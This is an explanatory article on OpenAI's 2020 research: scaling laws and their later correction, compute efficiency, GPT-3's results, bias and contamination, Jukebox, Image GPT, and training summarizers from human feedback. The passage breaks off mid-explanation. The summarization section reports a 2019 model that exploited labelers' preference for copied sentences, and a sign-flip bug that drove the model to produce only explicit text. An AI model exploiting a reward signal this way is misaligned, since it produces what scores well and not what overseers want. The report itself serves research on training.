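# OpenAI's Blog in 2020: GPT-3, Scaling and Summarization from Feedback

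## OpenAI in 2020 and the trends it measured

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2020 it published papers and posts on what happens when neural networks get larger, sold access to one of its models for the first time, and trained a language model on people's judgments of its writing.

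By 2020 OpenAI was no longer simply a nonprofit. In March 2019 it announced a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI was under pressure to make the move because rival laboratories belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not have to pay market rates for server time, and because Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment and left the board in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. OpenAI reorganized again in October 2025. According to its page *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

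OpenAI's best-known language model at the start of 2020 was GPT-2. A language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. The network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released progressively larger versions over the following months and put out the full model that November.

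The main publications and announcements of 2020 were:

- 23 January: *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, on how performance changes with size, data and compute
- 16 April: a multi-institution report on how AI developers can make claims that outsiders can check
- 30 April: Jukebox, a model that generates music
- 5 May: *AI and Efficiency*, on how much less compute a fixed result needs each year
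- 28 May: the paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2
- 11 June: the API, through which customers could send text to OpenAI's models
- 17 June: Image GPT, which applies the GPT method to pictures
- 4 September: an experiment in training a model to summarize from human preferences
- 29 December: the departure of Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, and several colleagues

### Scaling laws for language models

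Training a network means repeatedly running it on examples, measuring its error and adjusting its parameters to reduce that error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. In the 2018 OpenAI post *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used for the largest well-known AI results had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days to train. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, took roughly 300,000 times as much. The 2018 trend came to about tenfold growth a year. Growth has since slowed to about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report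 2026* (2026).

The benefit of this extra compute was harder to determine. To measure it, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers (the standard design for language models since 2017) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They excluded embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers, from the parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them, but this choice caused problems later.

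They scored each model by its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

The loss followed a power law in each of three inputs. Multiplying one input by a given factor reduced the loss by a fixed proportion, regardless of the starting amount, as long as the other two inputs were plentiful.

- Model size, N parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
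- Data, D tokens: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute, C petaflop/s-days, divided as well as possible between size and data: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Formulas like these are called scaling laws. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls, while the large constants depend on how text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by a little over 6%. The size trend held across six orders of magnitude and the compute trend across eight.

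At a fixed parameter count, Kaplan and colleagues could vary the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and change the loss only slightly. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one with GPT-2's proportions. This left anyone planning a large model with fewer expensive design choices to make.

A rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, relates compute (C, here in operations) to model size (N, in parameters) and data (D, in tokens). To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one pass over 23 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.1 × 10^20 operations, or 2.4 petaflop/s-days.

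If a laboratory gets ten times as much compute, the third law predicts that the loss will fall by about 11%, to 10^−0.050, or 0.89, of its old value. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, so the new model should be about 5.4 times as large and train on about 1.9 times as many tokens. The two factors multiply to ten, as the 6ND rule requires. Going from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days lowers the predicted loss from 2.66 to 2.37, which means the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from about 7% to about 9%. That improvement is modest for ten times the compute, but it was attractive because it looked dependable.

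The split leans so heavily towards size because larger models learned more from each token in these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Training a very large model and stopping early, at about 10% above the loss it would eventually reach, took less compute than training a smaller one until it stopped improving.

Kaplan and colleagues also acknowledged that their laws had to fail somewhere, because text is not perfectly predictable and the loss cannot fall to zero. The formulas also contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. Under the recommended split of compute, the data grows slowly, so the lowest loss the data law allows falls more slowly (roughly as C^−0.03) than the loss the compute law predicts (C^−0.050). Eventually the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data can support. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that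 this would happen near 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, and warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Only months later, GPT-3's training used more than a third of that compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the scaling laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them. They also left open whether a lower loss would translate into better performance on tasks that people care about. Both limitations matter for everything that OpenAI built on this work.

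### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on splitting a compute budget between model size and data failed first. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. They found exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With ten times the compute, both the model and the data should therefore grow about 3.2 times.

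Their third method shows where the even split comes from. They modeled the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the unpredictability of text that no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Minimizing this under C = 6ND gives a best size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The fitted values were α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, so the exponent is about 0.46. When the two penalties shrink at similar rates, neither input deserves much more of the budget than the other.

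Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0%, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, 43.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only one full-scale comparison, but Chinchilla's advantage in it was large. By their estimate, a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion training tokens, and OpenAI had used 300 billion.

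The learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters should be as training goes on, turned out to explain little of the disagreement between the two studies. Hoffmann and colleagues had reasonably blamed it, because Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to Kaplan's omission of embeddings from the parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible share of a big model, but they make up half of a model with around 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes. With embeddings left out of the count, the exponent for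 this growth was 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

A second group rebuilt the original experiment and repaired it one piece at a time. Using more than 900 training runs, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, got these exponents for model size on one of their two datasets:

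| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, approximately reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and optimizer settings for each model size instead, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting figure corresponds to Kaplan's raw result of 0.88. The published figure of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments. Warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the adjustments start tiny and grow. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, and some of the small models should have finished training before it ended. The fourth row shows the factor Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, which changes the exponent by only 0.03.

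Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to how parameters were counted, while Porian and colleagues attribute only part of it to this. The omitted parameters, the long warmup and the oversized batches all distorted the results for small models most, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Extrapolating that line to models a hundred times larger magnified the error.

Laboratories still fit scaling laws, but few now treat the Chinchilla split as a target. The split, usually summarized as 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people also pays for every token the model generates, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. So developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, reportedly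 trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. The laws also describe only the first stage of training, on raw text, and developers now spend on later stages too. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages, using a smaller model.

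### *AI and Efficiency*

Scaling laws of this kind hold the method fixed and vary the resources. In May 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown instead examined how much compute it took to reach a fixed result as methods improved. Their OpenAI post, *AI and Efficiency*, used AlexNet's performance on ImageNet as the target. ImageNet is a standard test in which a program has to identify what a photograph shows. The target was 79.1% accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses.

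Hernandez and Brown (2020) describe the full method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained well-known image models, mostly from open-source versions, with close to the recommended settings, and stopped training when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. By 2019 the best model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, because it needed 22 times fewer passes and each pass used half as much compute. GoogLeNet, an earlier leader in efficiency, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass used more than twice as much compute.

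The compute required fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, taken here as a doubling every two years in the computing a dollar buys, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer beat the score of a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

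Hardware and algorithmic progress multiply because better chips give more operations per dollar, while better algorithms give more performance per operation. If a dollar buys 11 times the operations and the job needs 44 times fewer, the cost of the job falls by a factor of 11 × 44, or about 480. Hernandez and Brown applied the same reasoning to the largest training runs. Compute had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency 25-fold by their measure, so the "effective" compute available had grown 7.5 million-fold. They rightly flagged that estimate as the most speculative part of the paper, since it applies a figure from image classification to game-playing and language.

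Hernandez and Brown acknowledged other limits. Their analysis relied on a few data points from a few tasks, all in areas with heavy investment and obvious progress. It counted only the compute for the final training run, not for the experiments leading up to it. It also left out progress in reaching a capability for the first time, which they thought was probably the larger share of progress. The headline figure of 44 is also a bit sensitive to when AlexNet's training ended. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the figure would have been 30 if its creators had stopped there.

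Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, raised the more general objection that the answer depends on the choice of benchmark and threshold. An old model can reach an easy threshold with a little extra compute, which makes newer algorithms look only slightly better, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain all the progress. Epoch found that this choice alone could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. Using its own statistical model of a hundred vision systems, it estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months. That range includes OpenAI's estimate of 16 months, so the objection is more to the method's precision than to its conclusion.

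### Efficiency estimates for language models

Similar estimates for language models vary widely. Using 231 models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a gain of about 3 times a year, based on what companies charge to run open models and adjusted for falling hardware prices. Dario Amodei's guess in 2025, quoted in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about 4. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed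 the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and estimated roughly 10 times a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that his estimate could easily change.

Most of these estimates put progress in language models ahead of the 2020 figure for images, about 1.7 times a year. They may not measure a steady stream of new ideas, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, while an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain they could account for came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the move to Transformers from LSTMs, an older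 kind of network for text, and the switch from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's, which gave a gain of about 3.7 times at 2023 budgets.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the hardware and algorithmic gains that *AI and Efficiency* multiplies together are not independent, because part of the algorithmic gain appears only when someone also spends more on compute. Their evidence is thin, though. They ran their experiments at no more than about 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23, which Ho called heroic. He suspects that much of the measured progress came from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" partly the wrong name for it.

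## Tests of larger models: GPT-3, Image GPT and Jukebox

Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss makes a model better at tasks people care about. OpenAI could test this with GPT-3. It has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token. OpenAI's page for GPT-3, dated 28 May 2020, has only an abstract and a list of authors. The details are in the paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020).

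### GPT-3's design and budget

Brown and colleagues trained eight models with nearly the same design as GPT-2, each on 300 billion tokens. The models had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually means the largest.

About 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is low quality, so the team trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled better collections, and removed near-duplicates. This cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from pages linked on Reddit, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The team sampled more often from the sources it trusted most, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

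In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues instead described the task in the prompt and changed no parameters after the initial training. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, and a one-shot prompt adds one worked example. A few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit in the model's 2,048-token context window, usually 10 to 100. For translation, it might list English words with their French equivalents and end with an English word for the model to translate. On multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

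By the 6ND rule, training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues give 3,640, roughly seven times the compute of the other seven models combined. The published scaling rules would have divided this budget very differently:

| Way of dividing the budget | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's fit | about 310 billion | about 150 billion |
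| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | about 51 billion | about 1 trillion |

The first and last rows are rough calculations from the formulas and don't appear in any of the papers. Kaplan's fit takes the minimum compute a run could need, using very small batches. A run at the batch size Kaplan's team recommended uses about twice that minimum, so the first row assumes half of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI trained a smaller model on more text than Kaplan's fit suggests, but GPT-3 was still more than three times too large by the later Chinchilla rule.

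Brown and colleagues estimated that the trained model used little energy, 0.4 kilowatt-hours to generate 100 pages of text. They also expected better algorithms to make such models cheaper. The cost of training a model at GPT-2's level fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 in January 2026, according to a post on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

### Test results

The loss kept falling along a power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend. Scores on most tasks rose with model size too, which was the new finding. GPT-3's own results were uneven:

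| Test (scores in %) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

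GPT-3 beat the earlier TriviaQA record without looking anything up. The system that held the record had been trained for the task and could search 21 million documents. On the reading exams, however, GPT-3 scored about half as high as the best specialized model.

GPT-3 did little better than chance on some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. It scored 49.4% on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and where guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues suspected that reading strictly from left to right was part of the problem, because going back over the text helps with these tasks, but they did not test this.

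With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. The 13-billion-parameter model got under 10% on three-digit addition. Ability seems to jump suddenly with size, but there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it is unclear how sudden the jump was. Memorization explains little of GPT-3's accuracy. The team searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from the test, in two common formats, and found only 17. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like failed attempts at calculation.

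For the news-article test, the team took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had each model write matching articles of about 200 words, with three real articles in the prompt as a guide. Around 80 Americans per model then read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 76% for the smallest model and 86% for a deliberately bad model. Results were similar for articles of about 500 words, at 52% for GPT-3 and 88% for the bad model. But the instructions forbade readers from looking anything up, and factual errors were one of the signs that a machine had written an article. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could sound like a news site, but not that it could fool a reader who checks the facts.

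### A dispute over scale

Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that making models and datasets ever larger was "not the path forward." They cited, among other evidence, a recent doubling in model size that had raised the LAMBADA score by only 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues replied that scaling still looked promising, since GPT-3 scored 76% on LAMBADA without examples and 86% with them.

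The reply is weaker than it looks. The previous record holder, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was about 3.4 doublings larger. Its zero-shot gain of 8 points was about 2.4 points per doubling, not dramatically better than the rate Bisk's team had criticized. The other 10 points came from the few-shot format, which showed the model that the answer had to be exactly one word. In that format, even the 2.7-billion-parameter model beat Turing-NLG. Size mattered here too, because the same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points.

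Bisk and colleagues also argued that a model needs experience of the world beyond text. Brown's team largely agreed: they expected pure text prediction to reach its limits, and suggested adding images and learning the training objective from people.

### Test questions in the training data

Because GPT-3 was trained on much of the web, its training text may have included the tests. Brown and colleagues tried to delete any training passage that shared a run of 13 words with a test, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores. For each test, they removed every question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with the training text and scored GPT-3 on the rest. A much lower score than on the full test would suggest that GPT-3 had memorized answers.

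In a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions overlapped with the training data, but removing the overlapping questions barely changed most scores. LAMBADA went from 86.4% to 86.0%. The score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell by 3 points, and the team marked that result with an asterisk. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, which suggests the overlapping questions were simply easier. The team left out several language-modeling tests because the training data contained almost all of their text.

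This is decent evidence for most of the scores but not all of them. On QuAC, a reading test with 7,353 questions, only 38 were left after the removal, far too few to support a conclusion. Brown and colleagues inspected QuAC overlaps by hand and found the source passages in the training data, but no questions with their answers. They also acknowledged that the remaining questions in any test might be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization. A search for exact runs of words also cannot find a paraphrased question.

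### Bias and misuse

To measure gender bias, the team gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities that a male or female word would come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of 388 occupations. The average log ratio of female to male probability was −1.11. Adding "competent" before the occupation lowered it to −2.14, while adding "incompetent" hardly changed it. If the logarithms are natural, male words were on average about three times as likely as female words without "competent" and more than eight times as likely with it.

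In text generated about religions, words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other faiths. In text generated about race, the words used with "Black" had consistently low sentiment scores, the lowest of any group in five of seven models. This result is harder to interpret because the prompts were directly about race, and the method counts a sober discussion of slavery as negative. Brown and colleagues concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases," but called the whole analysis preliminary.

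To assess the risk of misuse, the GPT-3 team monitored forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. After GPT-2's release in 2019, they had seen much discussion of language models there, but few experiments and no successful use. Threat analysts they consulted saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The team concluded that the danger was not immediate, partly because a person still had to filter out bad outputs. They predicted that more reliable and controllable models would attract more malicious interest.

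### Whether prompts teach or remind

Brown and colleagues did not know whether examples in a prompt teach GPT-3 a new task or help it identify one it learned in training, and they thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training, but some of their artificial tasks looked more like new learning. When they inserted random punctuation between the letters of a word, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

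Recent research suggests that both things happen. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads moved the model's internal state towards the set of answers that fit the task, and others moved it towards the correct answer within that set.

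Other experiments support the "remind" side. A model appears to compress the examples into an internal representation of the task, often called a task vector or function vector. Researchers can insert such a vector into a model and have it do the task with no examples in the prompt, as *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) recounts. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025), Yang, Cho and colleagues trained the vectors directly and got higher accuracy than with vectors extracted from a model as it read examples. If one vector can replace the examples, the examples were probably selecting an ability the model already had, at least for those tasks.

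But *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes four separate circuits, including one that recognizes tasks and one that generalizes by picking up statistical patterns from the prompt. Even the task-recognition circuit can sometimes handle something new, so it is hard to distinguish teaching a model a task from reminding it of one it already knows.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls this kind of learning "poorly understood" and notes that experiments often contradict each other because small changes in the setup affect the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes few-shot learning as activating stored knowledge and says it originally emerged at around 100 billion parameters. The LAMBADA result for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is hard to reconcile with that threshold.

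### Jukebox

OpenAI also applied the same kind of model to sound. Jukebox, released on 30 April 2020, generates music with singing as raw audio instead of as notes for an instrument to play. The main obstacle was the length of the audio. CD-quality sound has 44,100 values a second, so a four-minute song has over 10 million, while GPT-2 could handle about 1,000 tokens at a time.

Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *Jukebox*, got around this by compressing the music first:

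1. An encoder network converts each short slice of sound into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest of 2,048 stored patterns. The song becomes a string of codes, much like a string of tokens. A decoder network learns to turn the codes back into sound. The team trained three versions, which shorten the audio 8, 32 and 128 times.
2. A transformer with 5 billion parameters learns to predict the next code at the most compressed level, given the artist, genre, lyrics and position in the song.
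3. Two transformers with a billion parameters each fill in the less compressed codes, which carry the finer detail.
4. The decoder turns the most detailed codes into sound.

At 128-fold compression, a second of music takes about 345 codes. The transformer has a context window of 8,192 codes, or about 24 seconds. To make a longer piece, Jukebox keeps the second half of the window and generates the music that follows it.

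The encoder and decoder learn by minimizing the squared difference between the original and rebuilt sound, plus terms that keep the encoder's outputs close to the stored patterns. Trained this way, the model reproduced only low frequencies, so the team added a penalty for mismatches between the two sounds' frequency spectra.

OpenAI trained Jukebox on 1.2 million songs collected from the web, with lyrics. The reported chip counts and training times add up to roughly 24,000 to 26,000 days on a single V100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used. A top-level model with 1 billion parameters could not produce singing. Increasing it to 5 billion made singing possible, but mostly without recognizable words until the team also gave the model the lyrics.

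Jukebox has no headline score because Dhariwal and colleagues considered standard ratings of music not very meaningful and judged the samples by listening to them. This is weak evidence, since they were assessing their own system, but they were fairly candid about its faults. The music stayed coherent within the model's 24-second window and kept similar harmonies beyond it, but choruses never repeated. When they asked for hip hop by the country singer Alan Jackson, the model produced country music. In its *Jukebox* post, OpenAI added that the output was audibly noisy, that the lyrics were all in English and that one minute of music took about nine hours to produce. Ten musicians who tried it did not find it immediately useful for their work.

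Later systems adapted Jukebox's method. *KaraSinger* (2021) describes a lighter version for solo singing and notes that Jukebox tended to skip words. *JukeDrummer* (2022) adapts the design to add drums to a recording. *A Survey of AI Music Generation Tools and Models* (2023) describes Jukebox's singing as unique among music generators at the time of its release.

### Image GPT

In June 2020 OpenAI applied the GPT-2 design, almost unchanged, to pictures. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues asked whether a model that only learns to predict pixels also learns to recognize what is in a picture.

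For Image GPT, OpenAI shrank each image to 32 × 32, 48 × 48 or 64 × 64 pixels and replaced each pixel's color with the nearest of 512 standard colors. A 32 × 32 image becomes 1,024 tokens, a third of what separate red, green and blue values would need. Each model read the pixels row by row and learned to predict the next one, with no labels and no information about which pixels were above or below each other. The four models had 76 million, 455 million, 1.4 billion and 6.8 billion parameters.

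To find out what a model had learned, the team froze it and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the output of one of its internal layers. If such a simple classifier can tell cats from trucks, the network must already have separated them. Probes worked best on layers in the middle of the network, probably because the later layers are used mainly to predict the next pixel.

On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 96.3% accuracy, while SimCLR, a leading method designed for images, reached 95.3%. On ImageNet at the lowest resolution, accuracy rose with size across the three smaller models, from 41.9% to 54.5% to 60.3%. The largest model reached 72.0% at a higher resolution, but only when the team combined features from five layers, and this was still below SimCLR's 76.5%. Models that predicted pixels better also classified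 images better, much as GPT-3 models with lower loss scored better on tasks.

Image GPT's two big limitations were its training compute and its low resolution. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT* post, the 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 2,500 V100-days to train, compared with about 70 for MoCo, an image method with similar performance. Resolution was limited because a transformer compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. A standard ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels would have about 50,000 tokens, even with the reduced set of colors. OpenAI called the project a proof of concept and ruled out practical use.

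OpenAI moved away from predicting raw pixels. The *image-gpt* code is archived, with no updates expected. The conference version of the paper already reports an experiment that replaced pixels with learned codes like Jukebox's and reached 69.0% on ImageNet. DALL·E, announced in January 2021, also predicted learned codes to generate pictures from text.

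## The summarization experiment: training on human preferences

GPT-3, Jukebox and Image GPT all learned by predicting the next token of existing material. In September 2020 OpenAI published a post on a weakness of this objective. A model trained this way learns to imitate people, which isn't the same as giving good answers. Some of the text it imitates is bad, and because it predicts what a person would write, it may make up facts when it is unsure. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the paper behind the post, adds that the objective doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

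They instead trained a model on people's judgments of its summaries, a technique now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### The 2019 forerunner

OpenAI had tried this a year earlier with mixed results. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed paid labelers four outputs at a time from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked them to pick the best. The model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style from 5,000 of these choices. The team collected 60,000 choices for summaries, but the model learned to copy sentences from the text it was summarizing.

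According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), only 29% of the sentences in the model's Reddit summaries were new, compared with 99% in human-written ones. Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 of them and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 for a model that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But the labelers preferred a copy of a text's first three sentences to a human-written summary, and the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI attributed this preference to labelers wanting to work fast, since "if it copies, pick it" is a fast rule. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labelers 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

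A bug in the same project showed how closely this kind of training follows its reward signal. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the term that kept the text fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so with the reward flipped, the model learned overnight, while the researchers were asleep, to write only that kind of text in good English.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the 2020 experiment and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. New labelers practiced on a shared set of examples that came with explanations of the researchers' choices, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They could ask questions in a chat room and on video calls. Before seeing a post, they wrote down what they understood from the summary alone, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after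 reading the original. The team collected judgments in large batches between training runs. In 2019 it had collected them during training, had about half an hour to get each answer back, and often noticed bad data only after the run had ended.

Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test set of two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. These are good figures for such a subjective task, but OpenAI had selected and coached the labelers to agree with its researchers. The figures therefore show that the labelers had learned what the researchers considered a good summary, which is narrower than knowing what readers want.

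### How the training worked

Reddit users often end a long post with a one-line summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with a dataset of about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. The team took models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and trained them further to reproduce the Reddit users' own summaries.

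Next, labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries came from the models at various stages of the project and from the Reddit users. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

The third step was to train a reward model. This starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, with a new output layer that produces one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer the first summary:

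P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The loss is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler made:

loss = −E[log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))]

If the model scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.7, the difference of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance of being the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.47 if the labeler chooses A and 0.97 if the labeler chooses B. In the second case, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the team could shift the scale until human-written summaries averaged zero.

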